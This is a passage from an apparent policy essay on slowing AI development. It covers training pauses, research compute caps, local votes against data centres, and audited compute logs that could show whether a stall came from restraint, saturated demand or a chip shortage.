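By contrast, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's researchers can keep improving algorithms during the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these unused improvements a "software overhang", which could produce a burst of progress when training resumes. The compute trend could therefore show a clear gap even though capability progress hardly slowed.

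A cap on research compute would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI) by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer such caps to waiting periods because caps slow research immediately, but they would ideally combine the two.

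### Local votes against data centres

Voters can also limit AI compute. In local ballots on November 3, 2026, they approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.

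Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio communities banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts. The computers in the largest AI data centre already have about 40 times that much power. But these bans cover small areas, and some of the 41 measures were only advisory. A developer with enough money can build elsewhere, so for now the bans lengthen lead times, as a supply bottleneck would. A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

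### How to recognise a chosen slowdown

A cap on research could look like demand saturation. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of a company's compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. If every large developer made this shift, customers could suddenly use about 2.7 times as many tokens, and prices would probably fall sharply. An analyst might mistake cheaper tokens and smaller training runs for a loss of customer interest. Token use would distinguish the two causes, because under a research cap it would rise well above its trend.

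A common limit on pretraining loss could look like a technical ceiling, because several developers' losses would level off at about the same time, as if they had reached the scaling law's irreducible error. If small experiments below the limit showed that loss still fell predictably with more compute, the developers could probably have gone further.

Restraint can also coincide with a shortage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026, while Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with staff, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked capacity. A company that is short of chips or money has a reason to describe an unavoidable delay as a safety measure, so its announcement alone doesn't establish the cause.

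A developer's internal records would be better evidence of a stall's cause. Larsen and Dean propose that each developer log every computing job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking them. If the cause were restraint, the share of compute spent on capability research would fall, and customers or safety researchers would use the freed chips. If demand were saturated, more chips would sit idle. If funding were the limit, total compute would stop growing, but the existing chips would stay busy.

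These records could be wrong or incomplete. A company might run research on chips outside the audit or label capability work as safety work. Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

Other records can support a company's account in the meantime. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety-related projects. A chip shortage alone would not require that reassignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Outside evaluators with access to the company could check whether it applies that condition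 and whether the chips for the run were ready all along.
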